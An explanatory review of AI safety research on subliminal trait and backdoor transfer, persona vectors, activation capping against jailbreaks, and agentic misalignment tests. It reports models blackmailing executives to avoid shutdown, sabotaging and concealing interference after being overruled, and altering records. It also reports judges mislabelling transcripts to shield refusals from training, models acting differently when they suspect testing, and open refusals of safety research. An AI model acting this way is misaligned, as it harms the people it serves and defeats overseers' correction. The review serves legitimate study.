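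Feng and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, have since overturned the claim about LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, but low ranks need a larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Adding new examples increased transfer much more than repeating a small dataset many times.

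The effect does not require LoRA but appears far more easily with it. The finding about context still holds, and it makes the danger harder to judge. A trait that appears only under a particular system prompt may do little harm in practice, but may also escape a safety test that uses another prompt.

### What might be happening inside the model

Cloud said in IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* that the team did not know exactly how the effect worked. Zur and colleagues proposed an early explanation called token entanglement, in which raising the probability of the word "owl" inside a model also raises the probability of certain numbers, and training on those numbers raises the probability of "owl". Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer continued after they removed the entangled tokens, so entanglement can only be part of the explanation.

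Blank and colleagues offer a fuller explanation based on steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior in a particular way. They calculated the teacher's vector by taking its average activations with the cat prompt and subtracting its average activations with a neutral prompt. They calculated the student's vector from how its activations changed during fine-tuning. The two vectors grew steadily more alike during training.

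They then removed the teacher's vector while it was writing numbers, and students learned almost nothing about cats. Undoing the student's shift along its own vector after training removed over half of the effect. The account also helps predict which traits will pass on. Across 16 animals, students generally picked up those whose vectors could change the original model's answers, and the four whose vectors had no effect on Qwen did not transfer at all.

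This fits the theorem reasonably well. If a prompt acts like a small, fixed shift inside the teacher, imitating the teacher should produce a similar shift in an identical student. But Blank and colleagues also concluded that transfer needs an adaptive optimizer, a training method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, and Nief and colleagues both achieved transfer with plain gradient descent. Feng and colleagues may have explained the disagreement. They found that plain gradient descent worked with 100,000 different examples but failed with 10,000 repeated 30 times.

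### Skills and backdoors

Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that favorite animals are simple traits and that they did not know whether more complex traits would transfer. Dubiński and colleagues have since tested several more complex traits. Their Truthful AI team includes Evans and two other original authors.

In one experiment, researchers trained a teacher model to count letters in lists of words, which it then did correctly 95.2% of the time. A student trained only on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another, the teacher had a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present. It replied in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on numbers the teacher generated did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for men's names. In a third, the teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with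 the game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

Their hardest test used a skill the student could not have had beforehand. They built a small random network that turned four numbers into four others, and trained the teacher to predict its outputs. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always giving the average, the teacher scored 0.92, the student 0.38 and a simple linear formula 0.27. The student reached 0.38 only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. When it trained only on the teacher's words, it scored 0, although it learned to answer with four numbers.

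These results weaken the steering-vector account somewhat. For the random network, the best steering vector matched the student on familiar inputs (0.39 against 0.38) but scored much lower on unfamiliar ones (0.11 against 0.29). A single vector seems to explain a favorite animal better than it explains a skill. None of this shows that the most worrying traits, such as a model's hidden loyalty to one group, would transfer. Dubiński and colleagues used stand-ins because such traits are hard to produce and measure reliably.

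### Defenses

The obvious precaution is to train the student from a different base model than the teacher, but this is often impractical because developers commonly train new versions of a model on the output of old ones. Many alternatives try to find the harmful part of the data or limit what the student learns from it.

The training data that passes on a trait is difficult to find. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested methods that estimate how much each training example contributed to a behavior. Some worked well for certain animal preferences and models, but not consistently. Removing divergence tokens worked best overall, but finding them requires a comparison with teachers that have other preferences, so a defender has to know roughly what to look for. Persona vectors, the subject of another fellows' project, are another way to screen training data.

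In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) instead limited how far the student's activations could move along a chosen trait direction during training. This cut the rate of malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of performance on the main task. The method also requires the defender to name the trait in advance. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, general limits on how much a model can change made the problem worse, possibly because a tightly restricted student learns simple preferences most easily.

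*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a second Fellows Program paper, raises a different problem for anyone who screens data. The fellow Matt Clarke worked with a team that included Cloud (by then at Anthropic), Chua and Evans, who had all worked on the original paper. They instructed a Qwen teacher model to speak German and had it write 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael. A student model trained only on these sequences never answered in German. A student trained on the same sequences plus 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training longer on the original 5,000 had no such effect, and using 20 times as many of Michael's sequences produced German in at most 4% of answers.

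In the first dataset, German, number lists and the name Michael always occur together. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the student can therefore link German to writing number lists, which has no effect on ordinary conversation. The added sequences are number lists without German, so in their account the name becomes the better explanation for the German.

The same thing happened with inoculation prompting, the technique that Wichers and colleagues tested in an earlier fellows' paper. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen on examples of cheating, each with a prompt that openly asked the model to do whatever passed the grading script. After training on this data alone, the model behaved about as well as before, giving misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt. Adding harmless examples until only a fifth of the data involved cheating raised the rate to 15.7%. Under an ordinary assistant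 prompt, adding them did not change the rate.

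## Persona vectors: directions inside a model that track character traits

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and three colleagues looked for character traits in a model's activations, whereas developers usually discover a bad trait by reading the model's answers. For each trait they calculated a persona vector, a list of numbers that represents the trait inside the model. They used these vectors to predict, reverse and prevent changes in a model's character. *Persona vectors* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the paper, credits participants in the Fellows Program with leading the work.

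Chen and Arditi were the fellows, and in a later post they name the paper's last author, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, as their mentor. The other authors were Henry Sleight and Owain Evans, who also worked on subliminal learning. In May 2025, Lindsey mentored a related fellows' project, described in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*. That team stopped after learning that OpenAI had done similar work, and shared only some initial results.

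### What a direction is

For every token, each layer of a language model produces thousands of numbers called activations. These can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, just as two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of change, such as an increase of three in the first coordinate for every increase of four in the second.

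Many traits and concepts correspond roughly to directions inside a model, which is why steering vectors can change its behavior. Blank and colleagues used steering vectors to explain subliminal learning.

The basic technique is older than the program. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) trace it to a method that Rimsky and colleagues described in 2024. Chen and colleagues automated it, so a user only has to describe a trait, and found new uses for it in training.

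### From a description to a vector

The user supplies the trait's name and a short definition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then writes pairs of opposing system prompts, such as one that makes the model under study evil and one that makes it helpful. Claude also writes 40 neutral questions that the two characters would answer differently, such as how people should treat animals. The model under study answers each question ten times under each prompt, according to *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

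Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, from 0 to 100. The scores matter because a model told to be evil sometimes gives a kind answer anyway. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) adapted the pipeline in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* and kept only answers that showed the intended behavior and made sense. They used 20 questions to extract each vector and a separate 20 to test it.

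The vector is the difference between two averages:

v = mean of h(x) over D⁺ − mean of h(x) over D⁻

Here h(x) is the model's average activation at a chosen layer across the tokens of answer x. D⁺ is the set of answers that show the trait, and D⁻ is the set that do not. Subtracting removes what the two sets share, such as language and subject matter, but leaves any other differences between them. If the evil answers were also much shorter, the vector would partly represent length.

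Suppose a layer produced only two numbers per token. Two evil answers have average activations of (4, 6) and (6, 6), with a mean of (5, 6). Two ordinary answers have (1, 3) and (3, 1), with a mean of (2, 2). The persona vector is therefore

v = (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4).

Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the same direction with length 1 is (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching coordinates of this direction and a new activation, then adding the results, gives the activation's projection, which is how far it lies along the direction. For the activation (4, 3), the projection is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. The average projection is 7.8 for the evil answers and 2.8 for the ordinary ones, so the new activation lies 40% of the way from the ordinary average to the evil one.

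Steering can undo this shift: subtracting 0.4v from (4, 3) gives (2.8, 1.4), whose projection is 2.8, the ordinary level.

### Predicting a trait before the answer

Chen and colleagues focused on three traits: evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up information). They also tested politeness, apathy, humor and optimism. They used two openly available models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have roughly 7 and 8 billion weights.

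The researchers first checked that the vectors could cause the traits. Adding the evil vector made a model talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made it invent facts.

To test whether persona vectors could predict a trait before the model answered, the researchers wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging the trait to encouraging it, and combined them with various questions. They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and projected it onto the persona vector. Higher projections generally preceded answers with more of the trait, for all three traits. A developer could in principle use this measurement to stop a bad answer before the model starts writing it.

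The test was fairly easy, though, because the prompts openly pushed the model towards or away from the trait. A monitor built for the default assistant may be least reliable when the model is playing another character. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that the vector extracted for the same trait, such as assertiveness, differed depending on the model's persona.

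### Steering after training and during it

Training can change a model's character in ways its developers did not intend. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave much more widely. Chen and colleagues built datasets that produced this kind of change. One contained wrong answers to math questions, and models trained on it became more evil, more sycophantic, and more prone to hallucinate.

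The researchers first tried subtracting the persona vector while the finished model generated text. This inference-time steering reduced the traits but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

Their second remedy, preventative steering, adds the unwanted trait's vector during training and removes it afterwards, which Anthropic compares to a vaccine. In the two-number example, suppose the training data would move an ordinary model's activation from (2, 2) towards (5, 6). If researchers add v = (3, 4) during training, the activation is already at (5, 6), so training has little effect on the weights in that direction. When they remove v, the activation returns to (2, 2). In the experiments, this limited the unwanted traits with little or no drop in MMLU scores.

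Chen and Arditi gave more exact figures in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, a post from September 2025. They taught Qwen 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, each rephrased in 20 ways. They expected this to increase hallucination, because new facts look much like invented ones to the model, and learning to state new facts could make it more likely to state invented ones. They then used each kind of steering, just strongly enough to bring hallucination back to its original level.

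| Treatment | New facts answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Before training | about 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
| Fine-tuning, then inference-time steering | 37% |
| Fine-tuning with preventative steering | 79% |

Preventative steering was clearly better, but with it the model learned 14 percentage points less of what the training was meant to teach. MMLU scores did not reflect this loss because MMLU tests knowledge the model had before that training.

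Developers often would not know in advance whether their data were harmful, so Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering on harmless medical data. MMLU scores barely changed, and sycophancy and hallucination fell from their normal levels to about zero.

### Outside tests of preventative steering

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, November 2026) repeated the method on the two original models and on Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers confirmed that MMLU scores hardly changed, moving by at most 2.1 percentage points as they increased the steering. None of them lists the Fellows Program as an affiliation.

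The traits were harder to remove. Fine-tuning had raised them to between 89% and 100% on the judge's scale. Steering at the strongest setting reduced Llama's sycophancy to 27.9% but left its hallucination at 94.6%. One likely reason for the weaker results is that Tang and colleagues steered a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered every layer in their follow-up. The training data also differed.

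Tang and colleagues also checked whether steering changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. The table shows what share of attacks from HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, succeeded without steering and with the strongest steering.

| Model | Hallucination steering | Sycophancy steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 20% → 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
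| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 48% → 48% |

Training on the hallucination data had apparently made the models much more willing to help with harmful requests, so the large improvements for hallucination probably come from undoing that damage. For sycophancy, the results depended on the test. The 14B model showed no overall change on HarmBench, but its compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences could be noise. Still, a steady MMLU score clearly does not guarantee that a model is as safe as before.

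In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026), two researchers at Oxford, studied Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion weights. They tried the opposite of preventative steering by steering away from a direction associated with misalignment while training on harmful medical advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. The rise appeared with all three random seeds, and steering along random directions did not cause it.

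Drake and Eberstadt present this as a warning that removing a bad direction is not always safe. It also seems to fit the vaccine explanation. If researchers push a model away from a trait during training, the model has to learn more of the trait to match the data, and the excess remains when they stop pushing.

Developers may not need vectors to get this benefit. Wichers and colleagues pointed out that inoculation prompting, the subject of their own fellows' paper, follows the same idea but changes only the prompts. Developers can therefore use it even when they cannot alter a model's activations during training.

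### Screening training data

Persona vectors can also help predict what a dataset will do before anyone trains on it. For each example, the model writes its own answer to the same question. Researchers then compare its activations on the two answers:

projection difference = (h(training answer) − h(model's own answer)) · v / ‖v‖

If the training answer has an activation of (4, 3) and the model's own answer has (2, 2), the difference is (2, 1). Its projection onto the evil direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A large positive number means the training answer is more evil than what the model would have written, so training on it should push the model that way. The model's own answer is the baseline because an example can teach a trait only if it differs from what the model already does. Screening this way takes a lot of compute, since the model has to write a new answer for every example.

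Across eight fine-tuning datasets, the trait increased more in models trained on data with higher projection differences. Chen and colleagues then used the method on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of about a million real conversations with language models. They trained models on the examples with the highest projection differences, those with the lowest, and a random selection. Models trained on the highest examples showed more of the trait than those trained on the random selection, and models trained on the lowest usually showed less.

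This was still true after another language model had removed the examples that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining examples looked harmless. Requests for romantic or sexual roleplay scored high on sycophancy, and answers to vague questions promoted hallucination, perhaps because the model had to guess what the user wanted. Of the uses that Chen and colleagues tested, screening data seems the most practical, because it finds problems that people and models miss when they read the data. Like several defenses against subliminal learning, it has the weakness that the developer must know which trait to look for.

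### Choosing traits and judging answers

Zeng and colleagues at Emory University tested the pipeline on 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The models already showed many of these traits strongly, so adding a vector changed little. This was true of all nine traits connected with carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness. The largest effects came from traits the models normally avoid, including exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy.

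The standard pipeline failed completely for evil in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write evil answers, which left nothing to compare with the ordinary ones. Zeng and colleagues instead extracted the vector from a fine-tuned version of the model and transferred it to the original. A developer with a well-trained model could face the same problem and would have to train a less safe version to find the vectors that matter most for safety.

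Steering several traits together is also unreliable. Zeng and colleagues tried all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B and found that adding two vectors at once sometimes weakened both traits.

Some evidence supports using a language model as the judge. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini and gpt-oss-20b score the same steered answers for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and the two sets of scores showed similar trends. In *PERSONA* (2026), a study of personality traits such as extraversion, judges from three organizations also largely agreed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found high agreement between GPT-4.1-mini and human ratings. Different judges could still share some biases, and all of them score short answers to artificial questions, which may be a poor guide to how a model behaves over a long task.

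Moskvoretskii and colleagues, at the Swiss university EPFL, also studied where the vectors come from by extracting them from 17 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers publish copies from throughout its training. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, and these early vectors could still steer the finished chat model. The later training that makes the model a helpful assistant seems to suppress a trait such as evil without erasing the direction for it.

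### The assistant axis

In a second fellows' project, *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how far a model is from its usual role as a helpful assistant. This approach did not require researchers to pick a bad trait in advance. Christina Lu, the first author, was at Oxford and belonged to both MATS and the Fellows Program. Jonathan Michala came from MATS, and the other three authors, including Lindsey, worked at Anthropic. Lu and colleagues thank Cem Anil for early mentorship.

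The researchers used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are larger than the models Chen and colleagues had used. Each model played 275 characters, from editors and consultants to ghosts and oracles, and answered 240 questions as each character under five prompts. They averaged the resulting 1,200 answers per character into vectors, much as in the earlier pipeline.

They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The main direction was very similar in all three models. Professional characters such as evaluators and consultants were at one end, ghosts and bards were at the other, and the default assistant was near the professional extreme. The researchers defined the assistant axis more simply, as the assistant's average activation minus the average of all the characters, which gave nearly the same direction.

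To see when models leave the assistant role, the researchers had three other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations per subject. Coding and writing help kept the models close to the assistant end of the axis. Models moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or in which the user pressed them about their own consciousness. The latest user message largely predicted a model's position on the axis, but only weakly predicted how far it had moved since its previous answer.

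Models further from the assistant end were more likely to answer a harmful question, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But distance alone does not make a model harmful. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant end, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

The remedy that Lu and colleagues propose, activation capping, acts only when a model moves too far:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

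Here v is the assistant axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2v, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is already 6, nothing changes. Lu and colleagues set τ close to the assistant's average position and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play a harmful character. Without capping, these worked between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models. Capping reduced harmful answers from Qwen and Llama by nearly 60%, according to Lu and colleagues, or by roughly 50%, according to *Assistant axis*, Anthropic's summary for general readers. Scores for math, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence did not fall. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the value of τ by comparing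 many settings on jailbreaks from the same dataset, so the reduction may be smaller for new kinds of attack.

They also replayed a few long conversations with capping turned on. In one, Qwen had encouraged a simulated user's delusions about awakening an AI. With capping, it answered more cautiously and steered the user towards healthier behavior.

Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps models in their usual role came from 15-turn sessions and may not apply to much longer ones. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers 23 advanced models from ten organizations in coding sessions of up to 1,500 steps. Some drifted from their usual assistant manner almost immediately, others only after dozens of steps, and one hardly at all. However, drift in a model's manner is not quite the same as movement along the axis.

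### Tests on Claude

None of the models in the two fellows' papers was among the most advanced when the papers appeared. Outsiders cannot easily study persona vectors in the most advanced models, because doing so requires access to a model's activations, and companies rarely give that access for their best models.

Anthropic has since tested persona vectors itself, on Claude Mythos Preview. Steering with vectors such as "cautious" reduced the model's destructive actions, according to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of part of the system card (Anthropic's report on its tests of the model).

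Chen and Lindsey were later core contributors to a closely related paper, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which identifies internal representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. By then Chen's listed affiliation was Anthropic.

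## Tests of model behaviour: corporate simulations, auditing tools and smart contracts

Fellows have also tested what AI models do when they can act on their own, for example by sending emails, editing files or running code. In the best-known of these studies, from June 2025, researchers placed 16 models in simulated companies. They found a failure that Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent works against the people it is supposed to serve, as a disloyal employee might.

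### Blackmail in a simulated company

Each model worked as an agent at a fictional company, where it could read sensitive information and send emails without approval. In some versions the company planned to replace the model, and in others the model's assigned goal conflicted with what the company wanted. The goals themselves were harmless, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, according to Fox 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*. The scenarios made these goals hard to achieve without breaking rules or harming someone.

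In the blackmail scenario, the model knew that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Fortune (2025) and the software developer Simon Willison, who reproduced Anthropic's chart, give these rates:

| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

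These are only six of the 16 models. Fortune calls DeepSeek-R1's rate the lowest, but it lists only five models. In other scenarios, models leaked secrets to competitors or canceled an emergency alert that would have saved an executive's life.

In its recruitment posts, Anthropic credits the study to fellows but does not name them. A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), marks one of its five authors, Aengus Lynch, as having done the work in the Fellows Program. Lynch is also the first author, so the minimum number of blog posts led by a fellow rises from eight to nine, out of at least 39.

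### How much a contrived test can show

NDTV noted that the scenarios gave the models only binary options, and Anthropic wrote that models turned to harm when it was "the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals". A human employee in the same position could usually object, ask for help or look for a compromise. Dataconomy reported that Anthropic also called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived".

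Later work at Anthropic partly supports this objection. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude had treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters often do in fiction. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

Lynch and colleagues accept that such cases are not real incidents but consider them early warnings, which developers can use to measure a failure before giving agents more authority. They also cite a real case in which a volunteer who maintains the programming library matplotlib rejected an AI agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

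The 2025 rates are therefore a poor guide to how often agents will blackmail people in ordinary use. They are better evidence of a gap in safety training, and Anthropic came to use them that way. Kutasov and colleagues found that nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training was ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools.

Training Claude on similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests. When the training answers also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers matched that result with a much smaller dataset in which a user faces a dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Model spec midtraining, from another fellows' project, is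 a related remedy.

Kutasov and colleagues report that Haiku 4.5 and every later Claude model avoided blackmail in the original test. The result is weaker evidence for Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic had trained that model on similar scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same training and rarely blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognizing a test.

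### What newer models did in 2026

For the follow-up, Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in models from six companies. They wrote scenarios, had one AI model simulate the environment for another, and read the transcripts. When they found a striking case, they ran the scenario 20 times on each model, and GPT-5.5 classified the results.

In one scenario, set at an AI company, the project lead had overruled the agent's objection to an experiment on another model. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Other models often interfered too, but nearly always told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered and told the team in 13 runs.

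In a second scenario, a startup founder wanted help hiding from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. Many models altered company records for him. In a third, an agent at an AI company believed its employer was publishing a misleading safety result. Claude Opus 4.5 tried and failed to contact outsiders, then helped a hesitant employee raise the matter publicly. The researchers had no reliable way to count such coaching, so they counted only runs in which a model itself sent confidential information outside the company.

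| Model | Hidden sabotage | Altered records | Leaked information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
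| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each figure is a number of runs out of 20, so even a zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16% at the researchers' 95% confidence level. The researchers warn against ranking the models, because they adjusted each scenario while testing it on a few of them. A low score may only mean that nobody found the version of the scenario that would have led that model to misbehave. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of 20 runs, more often than any other model's. It hid its sabotage in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so suspicion of a test does not clearly explain its behavior.

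The fourth failure has the cleanest evidence, because the researchers could change one sentence of a prompt and nothing else. Companies often use AI models as judges to label other models' behavior, and use some of the labels in training. Lynch and colleagues gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused on ethical grounds to follow an instruction, such as one to help with mass surveillance. The judge had to label whether the model had complied, and the right answer was always no.

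Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time when the prompt stated that this answer would be used to train such refusals out of future models, and 16.7% of the time when the prompt stated instead that the wrong label would discourage refusals. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74.4% and 3.3%. Four models from other companies were wrong between 1.1% and 14.4% of the time under the first prompt, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

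A stricter definition of compliance reduced every Claude judge's error rate to between 6.7% and 23.3%, though several judges often declined to give a label. An explicit option to decline also helped under the original definition, but some judges still chose the wrong label. Sonnet 4.6 did so 26.7% of the time.

### Petri: one model tests another

Lynch and colleagues ran their simulations in Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025. The first three people named in Petri's citation, Kai Fronsdal, Isha Gupta and Abhay Sheshadri, are all listed as fellows on the later *AuditBench* paper. The fourth, Jonathan Michala, came from MATS, which helps explain why Anthropic has credited both MATS and the Fellows Program.

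Before Petri, a researcher who wanted to know whether models blackmail people had to write the emails, build the simulated tools and read all the transcripts. Anthropic describes how Petri divides this work among AI models:

1. The researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description in ordinary English of the situation to test.
2. An auditor model plans the test. It writes the system prompt for the target, which is the model under test, and invents any tools the target will need.
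3. The auditor plays the user and makes up the results whenever the target uses a tool. If the target refuses or becomes suspicious, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else.
4. A judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception and flattery, so that researchers can find the worst cases and read them.

According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version has 38 scoring scales and more than 170 seeds, and runs conversations of up to 30 turns. A full run usually takes a few hours.

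In a pilot, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for misaligned behavior, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic built both the test and Sonnet 4.5, and it acknowledged that the model's tendency to speculate about being tested made the comparison harder. Anthropic called the results "very provisional".

The pilot also led to a more informative experiment on whistleblowing, in which researchers gave models routine office tasks and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Models were more likely to report the wrongdoing when their instructions gave them freedom to act and when the company's leaders were involved. Some tried to report harmless acts that the scenario presented as misconduct, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that these models were following a familiar story more than trying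 to prevent harm, an explanation similar to the one later given for blackmail.

### Models that notice the test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. In January 2026, Anthropic tried to reduce this problem with Petri 2.0, in which a second AI model checks each of the auditor's messages and requests a rewrite of any that seem implausible. The developers also rewrote the seeds to add realistic names and background and to make opportunities to misbehave less obvious.

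Anthropic reported that the two changes together reduced how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. The rewritten seeds alone gave a 21.7% reduction, and the checker alone gave 37.2%. These reductions are relative, so if a model had mentioned a test in 40% of conversations, a 47.3% reduction would leave about 21%. The developers relied on what models wrote about being tested and had no firm evidence about suspicions that models did not express. The greater realism also led some models to overlook the subtler chances to misbehave, and those conversations tested very little.

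In the UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found that standard Petri could produce suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. They built a more realistic version that imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When Sonnet 4.5 compared transcripts from the two versions, it picked the standard one as more like a test 74% of the time.

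The institute then tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research. It found no sabotage, although two of the Claude models often openly refused to help. An AI grader had flagged some transcripts, but people reviewed a sample and judged every one in it a false alarm. When asked, the models could tell the sabotage tests from real use, and Souly and colleagues note that a model might sabotage research only when confident of not being caught.

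Lynch and colleagues found another weakness when they had Petri's auditor label the target's behavior at the end of a test. Claude Opus 4.6 mislabeled all ten transcripts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mislabeled seven of ten when told that an accurate label would lead to training against refusals. GPT-5.4 made no such errors. Petri normally leaves scoring to a separate judge, but that judge is also an AI model and could have the same bias. Anthropic had already used two auditors and three judges from different companies in its Petri 2.0 comparison, which should reduce the influence of any one model.

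In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds AI evaluation tools, partly so that people would trust results from a tool no AI company controls. Meridian now develops it with the UK institute. Version 3.0 has an add-on, described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, that tests models inside the programming agents sold by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It uses the agents' real system prompts and tools, so the auditor has less to invent.

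### AuditBench: looking for a known flaw

Petri can find bad behavior, but researchers don't know how much it misses, because nobody has a full list of an ordinary model's flaws. *AuditBench* avoids this problem by using model organisms whose flaws are known. Five of its 11 authors, including the first two, were fellows. One of those fellows, Simon Schrodi, also belonged to MATS.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favoring a country. They taught each model its behavior through either example conversations or documents describing the behavior, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit it. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behavior and training methods.

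An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every investigation with ten guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Many prompts from a helper model, with the target continuing plain text | 58.0% |
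| The same, with the target writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The same, with the start of the target's answer supplied | 51.6% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool failed in about two-fifths of investigations, even with ten guesses. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained with documents, but much less often on models trained with example conversations. Training on conversations may be closer to how models develop bad behaviour in practice, so the overall success rate could be optimistic.

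Petri's summaries lowered the investigator's average success rate but helped it find some behaviors it usually missed with chat. With the summaries, it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without them. It identified a hidden concern for animal welfare less often, in 37 attempts instead of 60. Sheshadri and colleagues used Petri's standard seeds, which mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so seeds written for other behaviors might work better.

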